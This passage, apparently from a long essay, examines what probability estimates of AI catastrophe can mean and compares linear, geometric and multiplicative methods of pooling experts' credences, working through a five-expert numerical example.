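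Another objection in the post is to defining an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some people do. No amount of waiting could confirm that a loss was permanent, because humanity might recover later. The panel's event avoids this problem because it is defined by a death toll and a time limit.

### A frequency in similar cases

An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year can mean that about 5% of similar drivers will have one. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, defends this kind of target by looking at what probabilities are useful for. Forecasts are *calibrated* if about 5% of the events given a 5% probability occur, and likewise for other probabilities. If you act on a large set of calibrated forecasts, you can anticipate how your gains and losses will be distributed. This holds even if the set is finite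 and no event has an objective chance.

It is hard to decide which cases are similar. People have compared human extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, to the industrial revolution and to accidents that kill many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The choice of comparison also largely determines the probability, since many species have gone extinct but the industrial revolution did not wipe out humanity.

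We could instead group a forecaster's predictions by probability and check, for example, whether about 5% of the events they called 5% likely happened. This avoids the need to find other AI catastrophes, but the grouped events may have nothing else in common. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that a forecaster's excellent record on elections is no evidence about the accuracy of their number for an unprecedented event. That may be too strong, since someone who is careless about elections is probably careless about AI too, but the election record is still only weak evidence.

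Calibration also doesn't pick out a single correct probability. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. A colleague with a satellite feed says 80% on a third of mornings and 5% on the rest. It rains on 80% of the first group of days and 5% of the second, which is still 30% overall. Both forecasters are calibrated, yet they disagree every day. The colleague's forecasts are more useful, but calibration can't explain why, because both sets of forecasts match the frequencies.

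### Nothing beyond coherence

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote that probability does not exist. Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"* that de Finetti was rejecting only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world. For de Finetti, a probability is always somebody's credence and is judged by *coherence*, meaning whether that person's credences together follow the rules of probability.

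Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to a catastrophe and an 85% probability to there not being one. If they bet on those probabilities, they would pay 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a catastrophe happens and 85 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.05 on two tickets that together are certain to pay exactly one dollar, so we can tell they have made a mistake without knowing anything about AI.

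This view has the advantage of not requiring a mysterious quantity for the experts to estimate, but it also gives no reason to prefer one expert's probability to another's. The expert at 0.1% is coherent as long as they give 99.9% to there being no catastrophe, as is the expert at 60% if they give 40%. If coherence is the only standard, neither has anything to be wrong about, and their mean can't be more accurate than they are. That is hard to reconcile with how people discuss AI risk, since they offer each other evidence and sometimes change their minds, as if some credences were better than others.

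### Voting on the probability

*Voting for Bins* (Karge 2023) estimates a probability by vote. It divides the range from 0 to 100% into equal intervals, or bins, and assumes that exactly one of them contains the event's objective probability. Each expert has a range of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, and approves the bin or bins that overlap with it most. Suppose there are two bins, divided at 50%. An expert whose range is 30% to 90% approves the upper bin, because it contains 40 points of the range and the lower bin contains only 20. An expert with no idea has a range of 0 to 100% and approves both. The bin with the most approvals wins.

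The method relies on a generalized jury theorem from Karge and Rudolph (2022), in *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier*. Like Condorcet's theorem, it assumes that voters judge independently, but it doesn't require them to be equally competent. The group needs only a *competence margin*, meaning that its members' average probability of approving the right bin must exceed their average probability of approving any particular wrong bin by some fixed amount. Some members can judge badly if others make up for them. With a margin of 0.3, the right bin will on average get at least 45 more approvals from 150 experts than any other bin, and chance will rarely erase a lead that large.

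More bins give a more precise answer but also more ways for a wrong bin to win by luck. For n experts with a margin of Δ, Karge shows that the right bin wins with a probability of at least P if the number of bins is no more than

1 + (1 − P) / (2e^(−nΔ²/2)).

(Karge also has a second formula, which allows more bins when the group is small and extremely competent.) Because of the exponential, the permitted number of bins grows quickly with the number of experts. For 90% success and a margin of 0.3, fifty experts are too few even for 2 bins, and Karge's table gives 2 bins for 75 experts, 6 for 100 and 44 for 150. The table rounds to the nearest whole number. The formula gives 5.5 and 43.7 for the two larger groups, so the guarantee strictly covers only 5 and 43 bins.

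Even 100 experts wouldn't tell us much about AI catastrophe. With six bins, the lowest runs from 0 to about 17%. Three members of the five-expert panel would vote for it, although one of them thinks the risk is fifty times as high as another does. With 44 bins the lowest runs from 0 to about 2.3%, and it would win again, this time with two votes against one for each of three other bins. (A panel of five is much too small for the guarantee, but the example shows how much the result depends on the width of the bins.)

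The larger problem is that the method assumes one bin is correct, which requires catastrophe to have an objective probability. Karge counts it as an advantage that the bins cover every possible probability and so always include the right one. If the probability of catastrophe is already 0 or 1, the right bin is the first or the last, and with 44 bins the experts who answered 5%, 20% and 60% all voted for wrong ones.

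We also can't check the competence margin without knowing which bin is right. Karge's table keeps the margin at 0.3 as the bins get narrower, which is generous to the experts. Someone whose estimate is three points off will usually still choose the correct half of the scale, but will never choose the correct bin when each is 2.3 points wide. The theorem is sound and would be useful for a group of sensors whose reliability a manufacturer had tested, but nobody has tested experts on AI catastrophe this way, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

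### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

In an essay written while they were at Princeton University, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, but argue that the published probabilities of human extinction from AI are too poorly supported for governments to act on. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for their evidence. A government that restricts people, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if the forecaster hasn't explained the forecast.

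They consider how a forecaster might justify a number. The forecaster could count past cases, but there are no suitable ones. The forecaster could also work from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, having observed thousands of small impacts and using physics to extrapolate to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that such judgments of AI risk vary by orders of magnitude.

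Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. We would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better Brier score.

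This result depends on mixing the rare events with ordinary ones. Someone who suspected G of exaggerating could look only at the 1% forecasts. If G had said 1% for 300 independent events whose true probability was one in a million, almost certainly none of them would happen. If 1% had been right, the chance that none would happen would be only about 5%. So a few hundred forecasts could expose a gross exaggeration if they were all about rare events. We would still have to assume that someone who exaggerates those risks also exaggerates the risk of AI catastrophe, so the difficulty of finding similar cases remains.

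Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that combining forecasts helps. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If most forecasters share a bias, averaging preserves it, just as it would have preserved a shared mistake about the ox. They say little about biases in the other direction. In a footnote, they explain that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom because of a high estimate, so possible underestimates are irrelevant.

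Aryeh Englander replied in the comments that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the essay that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. They promised to argue for the claim in a later essay, but it is still a judgment of probability.

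The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how degrees of belief should respond to evidence. This reply is less effective, because the essay objects that there is little evidence for these particular numbers, and a Bayesian can agree.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that everyone with a view on AI policy makes some estimate of the risk, and that using words like "negligible" instead of a number only makes the estimate vaguer. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, gives an example in which numbers show what two people believe about the path to an AI catastrophe. The first puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, and the second puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts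 down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the first raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand, while the second, who expected the attack, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

The first person's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million they started with. Hickman calls the change tenfold, which would have been consistent, so "one in a thousand" is probably a slip. If anything, the slip supports Hickman's case, because we can find it without knowing anything about AI, and we couldn't have found it if the first person had only called the risk negligible.

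Hickman also thinks we can learn whom to trust from how well people answer shorter-term questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they support forecasting AI's progress on well-defined tasks and its economic effects. It is still unclear how far skill at these forecasts carries over to catastrophes, and there is little track record to go on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists a lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's weaknesses. It recommends treating forecasts as one of several inputs to a decision, as military planners do with scenarios.

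Another reply is that a policymaker doesn't need a precise estimate. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, even a 1% chance that we develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to justify precautions. If so, precautions are justified whether the panel's figure is 5% or 17.2%. But the policymaker still needs a rough estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could still ask why the figure should be 1% and not 0.01%, and one of the five experts is already well below 1%.

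Other researchers have tried to make the estimates less like guesses. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ways humanity might survive AI and uses them to produce rough probabilities of doom. A critic can then say which part of the estimate is wrong. For example, a commentary, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), argues that the method will exaggerate the risk if it overlooks ways to survive, such as a world with many superhuman AI systems instead of one. Dividing the estimate into parts partly answers the demand for an explanation, though the probability of each part is still a matter of judgment.

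Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts much of the complaint about single numbers and suggests asking experts for more than one number. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share of seen faces that have one. But you know of only one star on six faces, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

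Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, their certainty that there won't be one, and their ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. An expert whose probability is 5% might divide the 100% into 5%, 95% and 0%, or into 0.5%, 9.5% and 90%. The Plausibility of a catastrophe, which is the first figure plus the ignorance, is 5% for the first division and 90.5% for the second. A minister would want to know which of these experts gave the estimate, because the second has seen so little of the relevant evidence that the next discovery could change their estimate completely.

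We still need to know what would make these extra numbers correct. We can count the faces of the die, but nobody knows how much of the evidence about AI we have yet to see. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are, like probability, "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and values them mainly because they let experts say more clearly what they think.

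## Averaging the probabilities

Whether or not a probability of AI catastrophe can be correct, a panel can average the ones its members give. *Linear pooling* takes the arithmetic mean of the members' credences, with or without weights. For an event A and a panel of n people, the group's probability is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where P₁(A) is the first member's credence in A and w₁ is that member's weight. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. If everyone counts equally, each weight is 1/n and the formula gives the ordinary mean.

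On the five-expert panel each weight is 0.2, so the experts contribute 0.02, 0.2, 1, 4 and 12 percentage points, for a total of 17.2%, most of it from the expert at 60%. If that expert went up to 90%, the mean would rise to 23.2%. If the expert at 0.1% became certain that there would be no catastrophe, the mean would fall by only 0.02 points. A chairman who trusted the expert at 60% less than the others could halve that expert's weight to 0.1 and give the others 0.225 each, lowering the group's figure to 11.9%.

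### Why a group might have to average

The best-known argument for linear pooling is a theorem that Aczél and Wagner published in 1980 and McConway in 1981. According to the theorem, if there are more than two *possible worlds* (complete ways the matters under discussion could turn out), linear pooling is the only rule that meets two conditions. *Eventwise independence* requires the group's probability of an event to depend only on the members' probabilities of that event. *Unanimity preservation* requires the group to adopt its members' opinions if they are all the same.

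Dietrich and List remark that this is surprising, because eventwise independence seems to leave a lot of freedom. The median, for example, seems to meet both conditions, but it can produce probabilities that don't add up. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in only two ways, loss of control and deliberate misuse, and at most one of them can happen. One expert gives 19% to loss of control and 1% to misuse, another gives 1% and 19%, and the third gives 1% to each. The median is 1% for each cause, so the probability of a catastrophe should be 2%. But the experts' own probabilities of a catastrophe are 20%, 20% and 2%, with a median of 20%. The means do add up, at 7% for each cause and 14% for a catastrophe of either kind.

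Weighted averages always add up in this way, because averaging the experts' totals gives the same result as averaging each part and then adding the averages. The theorem shows that no other rule meeting the two conditions always adds up. If the only possible worlds are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", there are no further probabilities to add up, and the five-expert panel can use its median without contradicting itself. The theorem therefore gives a group with a single yes/no question no reason to prefer 17.2% to 5%.

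Eventwise independence also prevents a chairman from manipulating the result through the choice of questions, and McConway proved that no rule without it gives that protection. Suppose two experts each put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, but one divides this into 49% for loss of control and 1% for misuse, and the other does the reverse. Geometric pooling, which multiplies credences, takes a root and rescales the results to sum to 100%, gives 50% if the group considers only whether there will be a catastrophe. If the group considers the two causes separately, it gives about 11% for each, or 22% in total, so a chairman could lower the figure by splitting the question. Linear pooling gives 50% either way.

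Dietrich and List think eventwise independence is too strict for some compound events. It seems reasonable for a group's probability of "snow or wind" to depend on what the members think about snow and about wind separately, but under this condition it can depend only on the probabilities they give to "snow or wind".

### Why the average beats the average member

The mean of a panel's credences has a better Brier score than its members have on average, unless they all agree. For the five experts, the scores are:

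| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the members' scores | 0.081 | 0.736 |
| Score of the pooled 17.2% | 0.030 | 0.685 |
| Difference | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The difference is the same in both columns because it is the variance of the credences, which doesn't depend on what happens. If m is the mean credence and t is the outcome, written as 1 or 0, then

mean of (pᵢ − t)² = (m − t)² + mean of (pᵢ − m)².

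This holds because each member's error, pᵢ − t, is the sum of the member's distance from the mean, pᵢ − m, and the mean's error, m − t. Squaring the sum gives the two terms on the right and a cross term, 2(pᵢ − m)(m − t). The cross terms add up to zero across the panel because the distances from the mean do.

Elkin and Pettigrew call this result the Diversity Prediction Theorem and think it could help an official who knows nothing about a subject and has consulted several experts. The official could pick one expert at random or average all their probabilities, and averaging has the better expected score.

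This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any panel. Five people who drew the same probabilities out of a hat would gain exactly as much by averaging them. A large gain does not mean that the pooled figure is good. If all five experts had said 0.1% and no catastrophe happened, averaging would have gained them nothing, but their score would have been nearly perfect. The average can also score worse than most of the panel. If there is no catastrophe, the experts at 0.1%, 1% and 5% all score better than the pooled 17.2%, and the mean of the members' scores is as bad as 0.081 mainly because of the expert at 60%.

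Elkin and Pettigrew add that only the equal-weight mean has this guarantee. That is true for quantities that could have any value, such as an animal's weight, but the outcome of a yes/no question can only be 1 or 0, so other figures can have the guarantee too. For the five experts, any figure between about 14.2% and 28.4% would beat their mean score whether or not a catastrophe happened. The median of 5% is outside this range and would do worse than their mean score if a catastrophe happened.

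### When new evidence arrives

Suppose again that the whole panel sees evidence that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. If the experts revise their credences before averaging them, they move to about 1%, 9%, 34%, 71% and 94%, and the mean is 42%. If they average first and then revise the group's 17.2%, the result is 68%, even though the initial opinions and the evidence are the same.

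Someone who controlled the release of an incident report could therefore influence the panel's figure by choosing when to publish it. The discrepancy would also matter if a court had to decide what a company's board believed. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a board that is liable for an injury if its collective credence that its product would cause one exceeded some threshold. If the threshold were 50% and the board had the panel's numbers, its liability would depend on the order of the calculation. Dietrich (2016), in *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups*, thinks that anyone who wants groups to revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem must regard this as "a death penalty for the averaging rule".

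The usual reply is that the experts' weights should change when the evidence arrives. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Daniel and Fang are equally expert, but Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse won yesterday's race and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Both then read that the horse won. It seems reasonable to trust Daniel more from then on. A 1968 theorem of Raiffa's gives the exact adjustment, which is to multiply each person's weight by the probability they had given to the evidence, then rescale the weights to add up to one.

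Suppose the panel sees evidence that had a 50% probability if a catastrophe was coming and a 5% probability if not. The expert at 60% then gave the evidence a probability of 32%, while the expert at 0.1% gave it about 5%. Their weights change from 20% each to 50% and 8%. Averaging the revised credences with the new weights gives 68%, the same result as averaging first and then updating.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, defends linear pooling along similar lines. Alice is 90% sure that there is no disease outbreak and gives 10% to a mild one. Bob is certain that there is a severe one. They learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice is now certain that it is mild. If we average their opinions now, mild and severe each get 50%. If we had averaged at the start and then updated on the news, severe would get 91%, because Alice thought an outbreak unlikely and Bob didn't. Yang argues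 that the second answer uses relevant information about Alice's reliability, so we shouldn't require the two answers to match. He proposes requiring a match only when the experts had given the evidence the same probability. Together with two conditions about respecting unanimous opinion, this weaker requirement leads to linear pooling, while the full requirement leads to copying a single expert.

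This is a good argument for linear pooling with adjustable weights, but a weaker one for the equal-weight means that people usually calculate from surveys. To adjust the weights, an organiser repeating a survey after a major AI incident would need to know how probable each respondent had thought that incident was, and then give some respondents several times the weight of others.

The order in which people consult one another can also matter. If Anya, at 20%, averages her probability with Bon's 60% and then averages the result with Carys's 70%, she ends at 55%. If she consults Carys first, she ends at 52.5%. Averaging all three at once would avoid this, but people often hear opinions one at a time. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider people whose revised opinions then affect their other beliefs. They find that, of the standard rules, only a multiplicative one guarantees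 that the order doesn't matter.

### Experts on different subjects

Linear pooling can give a group coherent probabilities only if each person's weight is the same for every event. This rules out giving a biologist more weight on engineered pandemics and a computer scientist more weight on loss of control, though that would be natural. Suppose the biologist gives 10% to a catastrophe from misuse and 2% to one from loss of control, the computer scientist gives 2% and 10%, and only one of the two can happen. If each gets a weight of 0.9 on their own subject and 0.1 on the other's, the group's probability is 9.2% for each kind of catastrophe, or 18.4% in total. But both experts put the total at 12%, so any weighted average of their totals is also 12%, which contradicts the 18.4%.

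Averaging can also create connections between events that every member thinks are unrelated. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, Bill gives 25% to a coin landing heads and 70% to rain, while Sue gives 60% and 40%. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Their mean credences are 42.5% for heads and 55% for rain, which multiply to 23.4%. But the mean of their credences in both heads and rain is 20.75%, so under the group's probabilities, rain is less likely if the coin lands heads. This makes linear pooling awkward for arguments with several steps.

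Elkin and Pettigrew show how a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit of $52.50 from Bill and Sue on a set of $1,000 bets. This works only because the pair price some of the bets by averaging and others by multiplying. If they always used the averages, the bookmaker couldn't exploit them this way, but they would have to accept a link between the coin and the weather that neither of them believes in. Dietrich and List are less worried, because they think a group needs to preserve independence only when it reflects how the world works rather than an accident of the numbers. *Combining Evidence* (2022) offers some reassurance too, by showing that if the members share a statistical model and each thinks that some data are irrelevant to a hypothesis, the linear pool also treats the data as irrelevant.

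### Agreement on separate evidence

An average can't be higher than the highest credence on the panel, even when the members have separate evidence that should make the group more confident than any of them. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, calculate the effect for two computer models, one given an image and the other the accompanying text. If both started at 50%, their evidence is independent, and each now outputs 80%, the correct combined probability is 94%, but the average is 80%.

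The same weakness appears when experts have good reasons for very low credences. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides almost all their credence equally between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have nearly proved that the monster is under the third, but the average gives that bed only 50%. On the AI panel, the expert at 0.1% might likewise have found something that almost rules out a catastrophe, and the mean would barely reflect it. Rules that multiply the evidence handle these cases better, but they overcount evidence that the experts share.

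Averaging causes trouble even for someone who only wants to defer to experts. Suppose you would adopt either of two experts' credences if you heard only one, and their average if you heard both. If the first says 20%, you now believe 20%, and you should expect your credence to still be 20% on average after you hear the second. Since your new credence will be the average of theirs, you must expect the second expert to say 20% on average. By the same reasoning, whatever the second expert says, you must expect the first to match it on average. Both can be true only if you are certain that the experts will agree, which would make averaging pointless. Elkin and Pettigrew take this objection seriously, but note that many other pooling rules face it too.

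### Is averaging only a fair procedure?

Dietrich and List conclude that averaging, even when weighted, has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one. A weight can reflect how good a judge someone is, but not whether their evidence duplicates someone else's.

Elkin and Pettigrew have since offered a defence based on accuracy. Suppose someone publishes a set of probabilities on a group's behalf, and every member expects some alternative set to be more accurate. The members could reasonably complain. Pettigrew proved that they can never all make this complaint about a weighted average, and that they always can about anything else. (Linear pooling has a related advantage for groups that share the same values and choose policies by expected value, since it never reverses a preference that all the members have.)

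The argument is strongest when there are several possibilities. The two experts who both put catastrophe at 50% would object to a group figure of 22%. But on a single yes/no question, every number between the lowest and highest credences is a weighted average of them. The five experts would all reject 70%, but they couldn't unanimously reject any figure from 0.1% to 60%. The argument favors weighted averages in general, so it supports the median of 5% as much as the mean.

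Another of Elkin and Pettigrew's arguments does single out the equal-weight mean. A group's members might want its probabilities to be as close as possible to their own, and the mean has the smallest total squared distance from theirs. But under another standard measure of distance, the geometric pool is closest.

Tammet and colleagues describe a situation in which averaging is exactly right. Suppose a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts, and the probability that the answer is yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other. The overall probability of a yes is then 55%, the average of the two. Disagreements about AI may sometimes be like this. If the five experts have five rival theories of how AI will develop, exactly one of which is true, and all five are equally likely, then the probability of catastrophe is 17.2%. That would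 be an epistemic justification for the mean, but someone has to judge how likely each theory is. If the experts at 0.1% and 1% had the same theory and differed only in their arithmetic, equal weights would count that theory twice.

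## Averaging the odds and multiplying the evidence

Lowering one expert's credence from one in a thousand to one in a billion hardly changes the result of linear pooling, although the expert would need far stronger evidence to justify the lower number. The same change can greatly affect the result of geometric or multiplicative pooling, because these methods multiply credences instead of adding them.

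### Geometric pooling

The *geometric mean* of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is √16 = 4. *Geometric pooling* takes the geometric mean of the members' credences in each possible world and then rescales the results to add up to one. Dietrich and List write the group's probability of a world ω as

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × P₂(ω)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one and c is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the worlds sum to one. If everyone counts equally, each exponent is 1/n.

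The five-expert panel considers only two worlds, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The geometric means of its credences in them are 3.6% and 78.6%. These add up to 82.2%, so we divide each by 0.822 and get 4.4% and 95.6%.

For a yes/no question it is easier to work with odds, because c then cancels out:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The panel's odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/4 and 3/2. Their product is about 0.0000002. The fifth root of that is 0.0457, which converts to a probability of 0.0457/1.0457, or 4.4% again. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, people also call this method averaging the log odds.

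The result is close to the panel's median of 5%, but the two rules react differently to extreme opinions. Suppose a sixth expert joins with a credence of 0.0001%, or one in a million. The mean falls from 17.2% to 14.4%. The median falls to 3%, as it would for any newcomer at 1% or below. The geometric result falls to about 0.8%, less than a fifth of what it was. A newcomer at 99.9999% would instead raise the geometric result to 43% and the mean to only 31%.

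An expert with a credence of zero has odds of zero, which makes the product zero whatever everyone else thinks. If another expert is certain of a catastrophe, the formula is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid this by requiring every member to give every world a probability above zero, but someone who types 0.0000001% into a survey because the form rejects zero still has an enormous influence.

### Updating before or after pooling

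When the whole panel saw evidence that was ten times as probable if a catastrophe was coming as if one was not, linear pooling gave 42% if the experts updated before averaging and 68% if they updated after. Geometric pooling gave 31% either way. In 1964, Albert Madansky proposed requiring pooling rules to give the same result in either order, a property called *external Bayesianity*.

The evidence multiplies every expert's odds by ten. If the experts update first, each contributes a factor of 10^(1/5) to the geometric mean, and those five factors multiply to ten. If they pool first, the group multiplies its pooled odds by ten once, which gives the same result. The same argument works for any evidence whose strength the experts agree on, and for unequal weights, because the exponents still add to one.

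A panel that pools geometrically therefore reaches the same probability whether an incident report arrives before or after the experts' judgments are pooled. But the experts' weights also stay the same, even if only one of them had predicted the incident, which is why Yang rejects external Bayesianity as a general requirement.

Other rules also have this property, including versions of geometric pooling whose weights depend on the members' opinions. Further conditions rule out all but ordinary geometric pooling, but Dietrich and List consider those conditions technical and not compelling in themselves.

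### When a veto is useful

A credence of zero is less troubling if the person who holds it has good evidence. Imagine someone will toss a coin twice. Two people each start with a probability of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Between them they know that the sequence was heads, then tails.

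The first person now gives 2/3 to two heads and 1/3 to heads-tails. The second gives 2/3 to two tails and 1/3 to heads-tails. Linear pooling gives 1/3 to each of these three sequences, although their combined evidence rules out two of them. Geometric pooling gives 100% to heads-tails, because at least one person gave zero to each of the other sequences.

Baccelli and Stewart (2020) prove a general version of this in *Support for Geometric Pooling*. Suppose everyone starts with the same probabilities, each person learns a true fact that rules out some possible worlds, and they all report their new probabilities for every world. Geometric pooling then gives exactly the probabilities a Bayesian would reach from all the facts together. It gives probability zero to every world that somebody has ruled out. The remaining worlds keep the relative probabilities that everyone gave them at the start,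 and averaging doesn't change these, however much weight each person has. Linear pooling gives the right answer only if everyone has learned the same thing.

The theorem is less useful to a panel on AI risk, whose members each report a single number. If the two people in the example had reported only their probability of one head and one tail, both would have said 1/3. Geometric pooling would also have given 1/3, even though their joint evidence made one head and one tail certain. The evidence that AI experts find also usually makes some possibilities less likely rather than ruling them out.

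Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, doubt that the theorem supports geometric pooling even where it applies. Harmonic pooling, which uses a different kind of average, gives the same correct answer in these cases. So does a rule that ignores everything in the other person's report except which outcomes have zero probability. If two people began with different probabilities, geometric pooling also combines those, which may not suit someone who wants only the other person's evidence. Their most practical objection is that anyone who can report a probability for every possible sequence of tosses could more easily say what they saw.

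They think geometric pooling is more helpful when people report how likely they find each possible *bias* of the coin. Suppose you see 70 heads in 100 tosses and a colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. If you both started with the same probabilities, pooling your new ones geometrically has the same effect as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. This gets the proportion right, but you have 200 tosses between you, so the group is less confident than it should be. With 50 people, the group is only as confident as if it had seen a fiftieth of its data.

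### Multiplying the evidence

We can avoid this loss by multiplying the experts' evidence without taking a root. Suppose all the experts started from the same prior odds, and each then found separate evidence. By Bayes' theorem, each expert's present odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that expert's evidence. To recover the likelihood ratio, we divide the expert's odds by the prior odds. We then start again from the prior odds and multiply by all n likelihood ratios:

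pooled odds = prior odds × (o₁ / prior odds) × … × (oₙ / prior odds) = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

This method is called *multiplicative pooling*. The division is needed because each expert's odds already include the prior, which should count only once. The calculation is exact if the experts' evidence is independent both when a catastrophe is coming and when one isn't.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of how much the prior matters. Two experts with separate evidence both say 25%. If they started at 50%, each has found evidence against the claim, and their combined probability should be 10%. If they started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, and their combined probability should be 50%.

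The table applies this to the panel. Each entry in the first five rows is the likelihood ratio that would have moved an expert from the prior to their current credence.

| Expert's credence | Prior of 50% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/999 | 1/53 | 1/10 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 1/5.2 | 1 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 4.75 | 24.75 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 28.5 | 148.5 |
| All the evidence multiplied | 2 in 10 million | 0.49 | about 1,900 |
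| **Pooled probability** | **2 in 10 million** | **2.5%** | **95%** |

A lower prior leads to a higher answer because an expert who started at 1% must have found very strong evidence to reach 60%, while one who started at 50% needed hardly any. With a prior of 50%, four of the five experts have found evidence against a catastrophe, and the rule multiplies all the evidence together.

Because the panel has five members, the formula divides by the fourth power of the prior odds, so halving those odds makes the pooled odds sixteen times as high. Depending on the prior, the same five credences can produce near-certainty that there will be a catastrophe or near-certainty that there won't. Multiplicative pooling therefore requires first settling what the experts believed before they had any evidence.

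Multiplying can also count the same evidence more than once. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who each toss a coin, pool their opinions, toss again and pool again. One sees a head and then a tail, and the other sees two tails. If they pool by multiplying both times, the first two tosses count double, and they end up as confident as if they had seen six tosses with two heads, rather than four tosses with one head. Multiplying the credences of AI experts who had already adjusted them after reading one another's estimates would cause a similar problem.

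### How much evidence do AI experts share?

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when all members of a group have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. They recommend multiplicative pooling when the members share only some background knowledge and each also has private information.

AI experts seem much closer to having the same information. They read the same papers, follow the same news and argue about the same few scenarios. Some have private evidence, such as unpublished test results they have seen as employees of an AI company, but private evidence is unlikely to explain most of the gap between estimates of 0.1% and 60%.

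That distance is also a reason to doubt that the experts share a prior. For groups with different priors, Dietrich and List suggest starting from the geometric mean of the priors and multiplying by each member's private evidence. If nobody on the panel has private evidence, this gives 4.4% again. But if the expert at 60% was at 30% before seeing some unpublished test results, those results multiplied that expert's odds by 3.5. Pooling the panel with this expert at 30% gives odds of 0.0356, and multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 0.125, or a probability of 11%. Ordinary geometric pooling gives only 4.4% because it multiplies the odds by the fifth root of 3.5, as if the other four experts had seen the test results and found no evidence in them.

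This seems the best of these methods for AI risk in principle, but it would be hard to use in a survey because each expert would have to report what they believed before seeing their private evidence as well as what they believe now. It also doesn't cover evidence that only some of the experts share, for which Dietrich and List say a more complicated rule is needed.

Partly shared evidence is a problem outside surveys too. Neyman gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for the same disease. If the tests are independent, the patient can multiply their likelihood ratios. But if one test is more likely to give a false positive when another has given one, multiplying will make the patient too confident. The patient could correct for this by finding out how often the tests fail together, but no such statistics exist for experts on AI catastrophe.

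### Extremizing

Forecasters often handle partly shared evidence with a rougher method called *extremizing*. It pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the panel's pooled odds fall from 0.0457 to 0.0098, and its probability falls from 4.4% to 1.0%.

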